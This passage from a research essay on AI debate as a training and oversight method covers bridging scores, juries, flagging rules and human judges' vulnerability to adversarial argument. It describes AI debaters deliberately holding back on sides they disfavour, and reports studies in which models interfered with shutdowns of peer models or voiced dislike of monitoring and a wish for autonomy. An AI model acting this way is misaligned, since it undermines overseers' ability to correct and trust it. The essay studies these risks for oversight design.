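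Reflection is therefore better at identifying bad verdicts than at confirming good ones. When several methods lead a judge to the same verdict, an organiser has some reason to rely on it. When they lead her to different verdicts, the organiser should report that the question is unsettled for that judge, and a developer should leave her verdict out of the training data. The remaining data will then overrepresent people with firm opinions, who may be the most loyal to a party. The developer should check whether the exclusions remove more judges from one camp than from the other, and whether the remaining judges respond more strongly to labels.

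## Choosing format rules that reward arguments persuasive across political camps

An organiser who finds that verdicts follow political identity can change the rule for winning. Training strengthens whatever that rule rewards, so rewarding arguments that persuade both camps could make identity appeals less effective, even when no redactor catches them. But some rules that look fair to both camps reward the same arguments as an ordinary vote. Most of the evidence comes from social media and factual questions, so applying it to debates about values is an inference.

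### Counting the same votes in different ways

Suppose Alice wants to open shelter beds to newcomers and has two arguments for it. Argument A persuades 95% of progressives and 30% of conservatives. Argument B persuades 58% of progressives and 55% of conservatives. The camps are the same size.

If Alice is rewarded for her average support, training pushes her towards A, which earns 62.5 to B's 56.5. If she is rewarded for her support in whichever camp likes her case less, it pushes her towards B, which earns 55 to A's 30. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, scored statements in this second way, rating each by the level of agreement in the group that agreed with it least.

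The lower-camp score penalizes divisive appeals. Suppose Alice adds a jibe to argument B that gains her 12 points among progressives and loses her 8 among conservatives. Her average rises by 2 points, but her lower-camp score falls from 55 to 47.

However, the organiser can't pick the winner by comparing the two debaters' lower-camp scores, because that rule always picks the same winner as the average. Every judge who doesn't side with Alice sides with Bob, so after argument A he has 5% of progressives and 70% of conservatives. His lower score is 5% and hers is 30%, so she wins. Alice's lower score beats Bob's exactly when her average is above 50%.

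The lower-camp score only makes a difference if each debater's reward is its own score, and the game is then no longer zero-sum. The two rewards add up to 35 after argument A (30 + 5) and 97 after argument B (55 + 42), because their total is 100 minus the gap between the camps. Both debaters gain from a small gap, so they might both learn to avoid any subject that divides the camps, even a relevant one such as whether a city owes more to its own residents. This shared interest can also give debaters a reason to change judges' values, and assigning sides at random doesn't remove that reason.

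A third rule keeps the game zero-sum. A debater wins only with a majority in both camps, and anything else is a draw. With large juries, argument A produces a draw and argument B a win. Small juries spoil this. Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be the chances that most of the progressive jurors and most of the conservative jurors choose Alice. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, her expected reward is

*P*₁*P*₂ − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂) = *P*₁ + *P*₂ − 1

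| Jurors from each camp | Expected reward for argument A | Expected reward for argument B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

With one or three jurors from each camp, the rule still rewards A more than B. The organiser needs at least five from each camp to reverse this, and more if the two arguments are closer.

The rule also gives a losing debater a reason to polarise the judges. Suppose Bob is about to lose both camps, 58 to 42 and 55 to 45. If he provokes a quarrel that cuts Alice's support among conservatives to 45% and raises it among progressives to 70%, he turns his loss into a draw. Under the lower-camp reward, the same quarrel would lower his score from 42 to 30. But that reward may lead both debaters to avoid hard subjects, so an organiser has to weigh that risk against the risk of a losing debater picking a fight.

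Under either rule, Alice could also try to win over more conservatives by appealing to their identity, for example by invoking churchgoers' duty to strangers. This hurts her only if progressives read the appeal and are put off by it, so every juror should read the same transcript.

### How Community Notes finds agreement across camps

The best-known rule of this kind comes from Community Notes, a feature of the social media platform X. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note publicly only if it appeals to people who usually disagree. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, call this approach bridging. They describe several signs that a system bridges, such as approval from people with diverse viewpoints, or ratings that don't split into two opposed clusters. They doubt that exposure to material from the other side is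 a good sign. Their doubt matters for debate because every judge hears both sides and may still vote with her own side.

*Birdwatch* (2022), named after the feature's original title, sets out the algorithm. It predicts how rater *u* will rate note *n* as

rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is this rater's leniency. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The term *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after accounting for viewpoint and leniency. A note counts as helpful if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40.

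The algorithm learns all these numbers from the ratings. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains why *i*ₙ picks out bridging notes. If one camp approves of a note and the other rejects it, viewpoint explains the pattern, so *f*ₙ is large. If both camps approve, viewpoint can't explain it, and *i*ₙ has to be large instead. When the ratings fit either explanation, the algorithm leans towards viewpoint, because it penalises large values of *i*ₙ five times as heavily as large values of *f*ₙ. (The penalties are 0.15 and 0.03, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).)

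A simplified version ignores μ and leniency, places progressives at *f*ᵤ = 1 and conservatives at −1, and minimises the average squared error plus the penalties. If only progressives have rated a note and all of them approve, *i*ₙ is just 0.16 and *f*ₙ is 0.81. If an equal number of conservatives then approve too, *i*ₙ rises to 0.87 and *f*ₙ drops to zero.

More surprisingly, the same calculation ranks Alice's argument A above argument B, as the average does. With equal numbers of jurors from each camp, A gets an *i*ₙ of 0.54 and B gets 0.49. The method corrects for an imbalance in who votes. If 90% of the jurors were progressive, a raw vote would put A 31 points ahead of B, but A's small lead in *i*ₙ would barely change. An organiser who recruits balanced juries already has most of this benefit. To make B win, she needs the lower-camp score or a limit on *f*ₙ, which is 0.32 for A and 0.01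 for B. That limit would have to be much stricter than the one in X's current system, which is 0.5 in either direction according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026).

The method finds the camps from votes alone, so nobody has to ask jurors about their politics. But X's algorithm uses a single viewpoint scale to avoid mistaking noise for patterns. If a debate about shelter beds divides homeowners from renters as well as left from right, a single scale may capture only one of those divisions.

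Evidence from Community Notes suggests that bridging improves accuracy but reduces coverage. Matthew Allen and colleagues reported in 2024 that 97.5% of 205 notes about Covid vaccines were entirely accurate. In the same year the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the American election for which users had written accurate notes, and found that X had not shown the notes to all users on 209 of them. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that notes below the threshold stay hidden, which can include accurate notes that one camp dislikes as well as bad ones. A debate organiser who adopts a similar rule should expect many debates to end without a verdict, particularly on the most divisive questions.

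People can also try to manipulate the ratings. A group of accounts could rate ordinary notes the way the opposing camp does, then approve a note that favours their own side, and the algorithm would count this as agreement across the divide. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) studies this kind of coordinated manipulation and lists some of X's defences, such as detecting groups of raters who act together and holding back a newly approved note until more people have rated it. An organiser who recruits her own jurors and asks about their politics before the first debate is less exposed than a platform that anyone can join. The debaters are a greater risk to her, because they can search for whatever wording raises their score.

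In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, a system that reads a small group's written opinions and drafts new statements the group might accept. It predicts how each member would rank the drafts, selects one using all the predicted rankings, and revises it after members criticise it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The system can't replace a debate because it has no opponent to point out what a statement leaves out, but it could be useful afterwards for drafting a summary of what both camps accept and where they still disagree.

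### What a jury can correct

Bridging rules need more than one judge, and using a jury might itself help protect a debate. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that if a judge makes systematic errors, debaters can steer the debate towards her blind spots. He proposes a jury as a partial remedy. A jury helps when jurors' errors are only weakly correlated, but combining their votes can amplify a bias they share.

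Both effects can be seen on a question with a correct answer. If 15 jurors are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 79% of the time. If Bob finds an appeal that lowers every juror's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 21% of the time. The same appeal would lower a single judge's accuracy by 20 points, but it lowers the jury's by 57. A jury therefore makes an appeal less useful to a debater if it works on only one juror, and more useful if it works on most of them.

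A mixed jury is well suited to countering political bias because the two camps often err in opposite directions. If Bob's appeal raises accuracy among conservatives to 80% and lowers it among progressives to 40%, the average in a balanced jury is still 60%. The same appeal would distort most verdicts in a jury drawn from one camp.

Carro and colleagues tested juries in their 2026 experiments on unfamiliar scientific claims. They took 216 people who had judged debates separately and afterwards sorted them into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. The table gives the share of groups that were right before and after the debate:

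| How the group decides | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by each judge's confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains are statistically significant, but most of each comes from the debate, since the groups also voted before it. In the three experiments that supplied these judges, individuals were right about 59% of the time after a debate. A majority of three independent jurors with that accuracy would be right 63% of the time, close to the observed figure. Weighting votes by confidence made only two more of the 72 groups correct, too few to show that it is better.

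Shared beliefs affected accuracy far more than the voting method did. After the debate, majority votes were right 83% of the time in groups where most members had started with a true belief about the general subject, but only 42% of the time where most had started with a false one.

Confidence weighting also looks risky on political questions. In Druckman and colleagues' experiments, party polarisation made people more confident in their opinions, so the method could give the most loyal partisans the most weight. An organiser can use it for factual sub-questions, such as what a waiting-time study found, but weigh votes equally on who should get the beds and tally them separately for each camp.

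Model juries have done worse, and adding copies of one model to a jury mostly repeats the same judgment. Carro and colleagues found no reliable gain from using seven model judges instead of three. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best jury of three models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the top models made mostly the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that a formula assuming independent errors mispredicted juries' accuracy by a median of about 8 percentage points on one benchmark, and that allowing for correlated errors cut this to under 1 point.

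Disagreement between models isn't enough either, because it may just be noise. An AI jury in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reached unanimous decisions only 38.3% of the time, and the researchers chose not to rely on the jury for their main findings.

For debates about values, the safest course is to collect jurors' private votes before any discussion and treat the discussion as a source of reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that deliberation can fail to improve a group's thinking on normative questions as well as factual ones, and it did not help human jurors in Carro and colleagues' study. Among models, discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of single-model panels fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Forcing panels of three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The mixed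 panels combined different models with different demographic descriptions, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

### Rules for the debaters

Winning rules act on debaters through the score. An organiser can also regulate what they do during the debate.

One rule requires each debater to begin by stating the other side's case well enough to satisfy that side's supporters. This makes it harder for Bob to portray supporters of open beds as people who despise their neighbours, or for Alice to portray supporters of residents' priority as bigots. It also gives judges from each camp a version of the opposing view that its supporters would recognise.

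People who hold a view might reject every restatement of it to handicap the opponent. A blind test can prevent this. The organiser shows people who favour residents' priority two short statements of their case, one by Bob and one by Alice, without saying who wrote which, so they can't punish Alice. She passes if at least 40% prefer hers, and otherwise must revise it. The rule takes extra words and time, and a debater could still write a restatement that is accurate but dull. Debaters should therefore also have to answer the main reason they have restated. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, the rules treated any argument a debater failed to answer as conceded. That rule needs an exception for identity appeals, or Bob could use them to make Alice waste her turns.

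The rules could also let debaters flag their opponents' identity appeals. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story experiment, only 30% of participants recognised the biased debater's bias, and they sided with that debater less often than the other participants did. If recognising the bias caused the difference and a flag made everyone recognise it, the share choosing the biased side would fall from about 58% to 48%. This estimate is optimistic because the people who noticed the bias may have been more careful judges anyway.

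Debaters can also misuse flags. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* mentions dishonest debaters convincing the judge that their honest opponent had lied, and a debater could make false accusations of bias in the same way. To limit this, the organiser can have one reviewer from each camp rule on every flag, and uphold it only if both agree. Suppose a debater gains *g* points for an upheld flag and loses *c* for a rejected one. Flagging then benefits the debater on average only if the chance of success is above *c* / (*g* + *c*). If the penalty is three times the reward, the threshold is 75%, which discourages speculative complaints. An upheld flag should remove the remark without deciding the debate, because the debater who made the remark may still have the better case.

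A third agent could do the flagging instead, by scoring each remark for appeals likely to bias the judge. The main problem is false alarms. Suppose 5% of remarks are identity appeals, and the agent catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of ordinary remarks. Out of 100 remarks, it flags 4 appeals and 9.5 ordinary remarks, so about 70% of its flags are wrong. If it blocked everything it flagged, it would remove more ordinary remarks than identity appeals. It should send its flags to the two reviewers, who can discard the mistakes.

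The organiser could use several flagging models and send a passage to the reviewers if even one model flags it. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* describes a similar approach for AI judges, which tend to approve almost everything. It reports that treating an output as suspect when a small minority of judges flagged it was far more robust than a majority vote. This lower threshold produces more false alarms, so it suits a system in which people make the final decision. Like a redactor, the models need regular checks for missed wording and for leniency towards one camp.

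Finally, judges can follow a checklist. Liu and colleagues suggest asking them to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other participants who explained their verdicts. This is again only a correlation, but a checklist is easy to add. On the shelter question, it could include writing down the best reason on each side before voting.

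### Objections to bridging

One objection to bridging is that it rewards bland statements such as "The city should treat everyone fairly", which offend neither camp and settle nothing. The danger is smaller in debate than on social media, because the debaters argue for fixed, opposing policies and a platitude gives no reason to prefer either. But the lower-camp reward still gives both debaters a reason to leave out important but divisive considerations. An organiser can limit this by giving the lower-camp score a weight of *k* and the average a weight of 1 − *k*. Argument A then earns 62.5 − 32.5*k* and argument B earns 56.5 − 1.5*k*. B scores higher once *k* exceeds about 0.19, so a weight of 20% is enough in this example. The organiser can also list considerations that both debaters must address, so that they can't both avoid a subject.

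A more serious worry is that bridging penalizes a minority that is right. In a society where one camp depended on slavery, an argument for abolition might have persuaded 90% of the other camp and 10% of that one. Scored by the camp it persuaded less, it would have earned 10 points, while an argument for modestly better treatment of enslaved people might have earned 50. Group discussion can also suppress a correct minority. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong answer 17.7% of the time. In mixed panels the pattern reversed, with minority judges abandoning correct answers 18.7% of the time and wrong answers 25.8% of the time.

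An organiser can use a bridging score to discourage manipulation in training without using it to decide what is right, and can still give a councillor the strongest argument from each side, including one that most people reject. When an argument divides the camps sharply, the organiser can have reviewers check it for identity appeals before reducing its reward. If they find none, the organiser can score it by its average rating. This only reduces the problem, because reviewers from both camps may fail to see why the minority is right.

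Bridging can also miss prejudices that both camps hold. If progressives and conservatives both assume that people who sleep rough are dangerous, a remark that plays on that assumption will score well in both camps, and reviewers from both may let it through. Professional experience doesn't reliably protect against such biases. *Man and machine* (2026) lists experiments that found framing effects and bias against out-groups among jurors and professional judges. AISI names moral blind spots as one cause of systematic error in human supervision.

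The organiser can add a third group of people the decision affects, and use the lowest of the three scores. If an argument persuades 58% of progressives and 55% of conservatives but only 20% of people who have slept rough, its score falls from 55 to 20. This doesn't prove the argument wrong, since the third group has its own interests, but it gives the organiser a reason to examine why the argument failed to persuade them. Each added group also gets a near-veto, so she should choose groups before the debate, based on how the policy affects them. For people who can't serve on a jury, such as young children or future residents, she can use a swap test, which changes whom a policy harms but not the size of the harm.

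### Matching rules to incentives

These rules work on different incentives, so an organiser can combine them. They would supplement redaction and hidden judge profiles.

| Rule | Incentive it weakens | Incentive that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Each debater earns its lower-camp score | Winning one camp by repelling the other | Avoiding relevant subjects that divide the camps |
| A win needs a majority in both camps | Relying on one camp's support to win | Polarising the camps to turn a loss into a draw |
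| Community Notes scoring | Appealing to whichever camp has more jurors | Winning one camp by a large margin |
| A politically mixed jury | Exploiting one juror's or one camp's weakness | Exploiting weaknesses that most jurors share |
| Restating the other side's case first | Caricaturing the opposing camp | Making the restatement accurate but dull |
| Opponents flag identity appeals, at a cost if reviewers reject the flag | Making open identity appeals | Making appeals too subtle for reviewers to uphold |
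| A third agent flags likely bias | Making appeals that the opponent overlooks | Finding wording that the agent misses |
| A checklist for judges | Distracting judges from the reasons | Making weak reasons look strong |

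## Running debates on questions about AI itself

All these rules assume that each debater is trying to win. That is less certain when the question is about AI itself, such as whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, more autonomy or lighter oversight. Both debaters are AI systems and may lean towards the same answer. The one assigned to argue against that answer could then make less effort, and the judge would hear a weaker case for that side than it could have made.

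### When both debaters favour the same answer

Suppose a city uses an AI system to allocate shelter beds, and an official has to approve each decision. Alice argues that the system should act without approval, and Bob argues that the official should stay. Let *p* be the chance that the judge sides with Alice, and let a win be worth 1. A debater that values only winning gets *p* as Alice or 1 − *p* as Bob. Now suppose both also value more autonomy for AI systems, by an amount *k*. Bob's expected payoff becomes

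(1 − *p*) + *kp* = 1 − (1 − *k*)*p*

If *k* is 0.5, Bob gains only half as much as before by lowering *p*, so he has less reason to search for a difficult argument. If *k* is above 1, he does better by losing. The payoffs add up to 1 + 2*kp*, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and both debaters gain from a judge who is more sympathetic to AI, whichever side each is assigned.

Training should reduce the problem, because a debater that holds back loses reward. But this protection is weak if questions about AI rarely come up in training, or if the debater behaves differently once it is advising a real official.

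A debater with no stake in the answer may also be less persuasive on one side, as the models in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* were. In an experiment reported in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), researchers told a model which side to argue in spoken conversations. The model moved people towards whichever side it argued for, but further for one side than the other, and it used different rhetorical techniques for each.

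### Goals, habits and a taste for model-written text

The best evidence of a shared goal comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. Every model tested, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, sometimes acted to protect another model, for example by interfering with a shutdown, although nobody had given it that goal. A debater with the same tendency might defend the official's role weakly. However, the experiments examined models' actions, not their arguments about policy, and the behaviour may not come from a goal. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers also considered a general aversion to harming other agents, and patterns copied from human writing about protecting others, as possible explanations.

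There is more evidence that models habitually favour AI. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that when people ask models for advice on investments, studies or careers, AI appears in most of the recommendation lists and usually comes first. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the salary that models predicted by about 10%. These results show a favourable view of AI as a business, not a view on how governments should regulate it. Direct measurements of models' views on AI policy seem scarce, so an organiser will probably have to make her own.

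Some models favour their own developer. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and had other models score how favourable the answers were. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible favouritism towards a model's own developer, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear favouritism. The experiment can't show whether developers intended this, caused it by accident (perhaps by training on their employees' writing) or had no part in it. Among the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest models showed the least, but they may also have been better at recognising a test.

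Models' statements about their own moral status also vary by developer. *The state of AI consciousness research* describes earlier work in which models, especially those trained on human feedback, strongly endorsed the statement "I am a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests count morally. Most chatbots now say they aren't conscious, according to Scientific American, while Anthropic's Claude 4 said it was uncertain. *Consciousness Cluster* attributes Claude's position to the written principles Anthropic trains it on.

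*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) measured these differences across 115 models. Each model chose a creative writing task for its own enjoyment, then did it and described what the experience was like. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and denied having experiences in 18.0%. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models denied both in 82% to 95% of conversations, while GPT-5.1 denied preferences in 5% and experiences in 85%. DeTure, who wrote the paper with Claude's help, argues that developers have trained models to misrepresent themselves. But the questions assumed that the models had preferences and experiences, so a model that played along would have counted as not denying them.

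Other researchers have tried to check whether such denials are sincere, with conflicting results. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) tested several open-weight models using methods for detecting whether a model believes its own statements, and concluded that the models aren't lying when they deny being sentient. Tangermann, in *If You Turn Down an AI's Ability to Lie*, reports research in which models claimed to be self-aware more often when researchers suppressed their capacity to lie. Both approaches work only if the researchers have correctly identified what lying looks like inside a model.

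Training can change how a model describes itself. *Consciousness Cluster* trained GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, to say that it is. The model then expressed preferences that weren't in the training examples. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), these included sadness about shutdown, a dislike of having its reasoning monitored and a desire for autonomy, and the effect was smaller in two open-weight models. A developer's decision about how a model should describe itself could therefore also change how it argues about oversight.

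The third possible source of slant is that models may prefer text like their own. In a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, five models chose between a person's description of an item and a model's description of it. The models picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges picked them 36% of the time. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* to test whether each model especially favoured its own text. The estimated extra preference was only 1.9 percentage points (uncertainty range −0.8 to 4.6). These are old models, but the result suggests that replacing a judge model with another company's might not remove the bias.

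This preference seems to be about style and not loyalty to AI. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that model judges strongly favoured unlabelled AI-written stories over human ones, though people rated the two about equally. But when *The human-authorship halo* (2025) tested literary style, models chose AI-written text about 50% of the time without labels, 40% when it was labelled as AI-written and 63% when it was wrongly labelled as human. Models loyal to AI would have chosen the text more often with the AI label than with the human one. A preference for AI-written text gives neither AI debater an obvious advantage over the other, but it could hurt a person who joins the debate.

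### How divided people are about AI

Americans in both parties largely agree about AI rights and human control but are more divided on other AI questions. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool controlled by humans. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports similar agreement about controlling AI, but Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) found a clear split over international coordination. The table also includes polls from Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues' *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (2025), The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

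| View | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI should eventually be eligible for legal rights | 11% | 11% | The Center Square |
| Developers shouldn't build powerful AI until they can control it | 84% | 83% | Tech.co |
| Government should strictly regulate AI (April 2025) | 66% | 54% | Eichen and colleagues |
| Government should do more to regulate AI (Georgia only, October 2026) | 82% | 61% | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
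| AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | Los Angeles Times |
| There is a high risk that AI will cause human extinction | 40% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |
| The US should coordinate AI regulation with other countries | About 60% | About 40% | Fox News |

The two regulation polls used different questions and surveyed different populations, so they don't show that the gap has grown. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives better evidence of change because it repeated the same question. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The parties were level in 2025, and by June 2026 the figures were 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans accounted for most of the change. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) still found in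 September that views on AI don't closely follow partisanship.

A debater can exploit the growing gap by telling a progressive judge that only technology billionaires want lighter oversight, or a conservative judge that only people who want Brussels to govern American industry support more oversight. The parties have swapped places on concern about AI, so an organiser who relies on a 2023 list of party cues could misjudge which side a remark favours.

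AI rights pose a different problem, because a jury balanced by party will be almost entirely on one side. A bridging rule based on party would mostly reward agreement with what both parties already think. Balancing the jury by jurors' prior views on AI makes more sense. Age and expertise also matter. In the Center Square poll, 21% of people under 30 supported eventual rights. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked whether governments should already regulate AI systems that might have subjective experience. The public leaned towards yes, averaging 0.81 on a scale from −2 to 2, while AI researchers averaged −0.09.

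### Can a debater change these views?

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 815 people in the United States before and after they read about AI. Most read neutral articles that described AI systems either in human terms, such as thinking and deciding, or in mechanical terms. The wording had little or no effect on their views on questions such as whether people might lose control of AI. But the 97 people who read articles warning of catastrophic risks changed their views substantially. This suggests that a debater can move judges more by arguing about danger than by describing AI in human terms. However, the survey measured opinions only straight after reading, and a neutral article that uses human terms is very different from an AI system arguing on its own behalf.

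Conversation may have longer-lasting effects. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people a month after they had discussed political issues with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion remained. Those issues weren't about AI, and none of these experiments had an AI system argue for its own rights or autonomy, so we don't know how large an effect such arguments would have.

Warnings offer some protection. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found in two studies that people became harder to persuade after learning that someone can instruct a model to persuade them. But warnings can also weaken accurate arguments. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive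 when people had heard that it was politically biased. An organiser who tells judges only that AI debaters may favour AI therefore puts whoever argues for giving AI moral consideration at a disadvantage. She should warn judges that a debater may overstate or understate the case for it.

### Too much sympathy, or too little

Suppose Alice argues that a company should consider an AI system's preferences before shutting it down permanently. She could inflate the judge's sympathy by describing the system as frightened and lonely, or by begging on its behalf. But if her developer has trained her to deny having any interests, she may open by conceding that AI systems are only programs and want nothing, and the judge would then reject her side without having heard the case for it.

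To avoid both errors, judges should not count a debater's statements about its own inner life as evidence. GPT-4.1 made opposite claims before and after extra training, so neither "I am afraid" nor "I feel nothing" gives the judge much information. Debaters can still cite published research and argue about what it shows.

A debater can make a fair case that AI systems deserve moral consideration without claiming that they are conscious. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) proposes comparing what models say they prefer with what they choose, because many theories link welfare to getting what one prefers. Kyle Fish, who studies AI welfare at Anthropic, estimates a roughly 20% chance that current models have some conscious experience, according to Luisa Rodriguez. Alice could argue that a 20% chance justifies modest precautions. Bob could reply that training can produce consistent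 preferences without any experience behind them, and that Fish works for a company that sells such a system. He could also cite Tangermann, who notes that very few serious experts think today's models are conscious. A judge should hear all of this before deciding.

To check whether a debater has left out important considerations, the organiser can ask two people who disagree about AI to list the main ones on each side before the debate, then count how many each debater raises. If Bob raises only four of the ten reasons for keeping the official in the shelter example, the organiser can ask the same model to defend the official's role when a private contractor's human staff, rather than an AI, allocate the beds. If it raises eight of ten comparable reasons there, something about the subject of AI is probably weakening its case. The count won't show whether a goal or a habit is responsible,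 but the judge needs the missing reasons either way.

### Precautions

Finke and Casper suggest that journalists and researchers use models from more than one company, or no AI at all, for politically charged work. Using debaters from different developers helps against some kinds of slant but not others:

| Source of slant | Different developers | A human advocate |
|---|---|---|
| A goal that many models share | Little help | Helps |
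| A habit from one developer's policies | Helps | Helps |
| A habit from training data that developers have in common | Little help | Helps |
| A model judge's taste for model-written text | No help | Could make the bias matter more |

Developers may also share an interest in lighter regulation, so debaters that favour their own developers may be biased in the same direction even when they come from rival companies.

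The organiser should first measure each model's stance by asking it the question without assigning it a side. If two models disagree, each can argue for its own answer. If every available model leans the same way, the organiser could train one to take the opposite view, but *Consciousness Cluster* shows that this may also change its other preferences. Appointing a human advocate for the neglected side is safer. The advocate could argue for keeping the official in one debate and for moral consideration in another.

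An advocate who debates an AI system alone would be at a disadvantage, because AI systems have out-persuaded even elite human debaters. The advocate would do better to work with the AI debater on the neglected side, striking unnecessary concessions and adding reasons it has left out, which the other debater must then answer. None of the studies above tested this arrangement. People should give the final verdict, since a model judge may share the debaters' slant and may rate their prose above the advocate's. If a model has to judge, the organiser should first paraphrase both sides into the same style.

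If the judges hear many debates about AI, the organiser should include questions about AI when she compares changes in their values with changes in a control panel's, because public opinion on AI is already changing.

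## Judging how far human moral judgment can withstand adversarial argument

Redaction, hidden profiles and human advocates protect judges from tactics that an organiser knows about. But a debater trained on thousands of verdicts may also find arguments that nobody has listed. People develop their moral judgment by dealing with ordinary matters such as promises, debts, injuries and neighbours. That judgment may fail on arguments very unlike any they have met, and an optimiser can search for such arguments.

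For example, Alice could tell the judge that turning newcomers away from a shelter sets a precedent with a one-in-a-billion chance of harming a trillion future people. The expected harm is 1,000 people, which outweighs the forty newcomers outside tonight and everyone on the residents' waiting list. Bob could reply that opening the beds has an equally remote chance of ruining cities for centuries. Hardly anyone has practice weighing such chances, so the verdict could depend on which debater words the argument better.

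A debater can tell from the verdict whether an argument worked, but the judge has no equally simple way to tell whether she has learned something or been tricked. This gives an adversarial debater an advantage on moral questions that it wouldn't have in arithmetic.

### How far the comparison with image classifiers goes

AIhub's *Unsolved ML safety problems* (2021) describes how a small, carefully crafted change to a picture can make a neural network misclassify it with high confidence. Machine learning researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Human moral judgment might have the same weakness, since people also learn from a limited range of cases and can feel certain about cases outside that range.

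The comparison is imperfect in several ways. Researchers can show that an image classifier made a mistake, because a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat after someone alters a few pixels. Moral questions have no agreed correct answer to check a judge's decision against. If a judge accepts Alice's argument about the trillion people, some philosophers would say that a trick with large numbers had fooled the judge, and others that the judge had finally given future people the weight they deserve.

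Unlike a simple classifier, people can also check their intuitions and their explicit reasoning against each other. A judge who accepts every step of an argument but finds its conclusion monstrous can stop and look for the flaw. This safeguard fails when intuition and reasoning go wrong in the same direction, as they may when the judge wants the conclusion to be true.

Finally, an attacker can try a vast number of altered pictures on a classifier, but a human judge reads only a few debates and can grow suspicious. During training, however, debaters mostly face the simulated judge, a machine learning model that they can test repeatedly. The comparison with image classifiers therefore fits the simulated judge better than it fits a councillor who reads one debate.

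Some human judges in Carro and colleagues' debates corrected their mistakes. This gives some reason for optimism, but it is weak evidence of how well judges would resist moral arguments that a debater has refined over thousands of verdicts.

### Accepting only arguments that survive errors

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) sets out two responses to systems that an adversary can exploit. Developers can make the systems harder to fool, or they can design alignment methods that still work when something fools them. The second approach can also be applied to people, and Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a way to do it in debate. His protocol works as follows:

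1. The organiser assumes that judges answer at most a small share of questions wrongly, written ε. She doesn't need to know which ones.
2. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her.
3. After seeing the statement, Bob chooses a rule that picks out the questions on which he rejects the judges' answers.
4. The organiser draws sample questions to check that Bob's rule covers no more than a share ε of them.
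5. During the debate, whenever a judge answers a question that the rule covers, Bob can replace the answer with any other.
6. Alice wins only if her case survives.

If Alice's statement is false and she could win only because judges err, Bob can overturn those errors because they affect at most ε of the questions. If her statement is true and her case has enough extra support, he can't overturn enough answers to defeat it. Irving concludes that, with perfect players, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement is robust to an ε share of errors. He is less sure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power.

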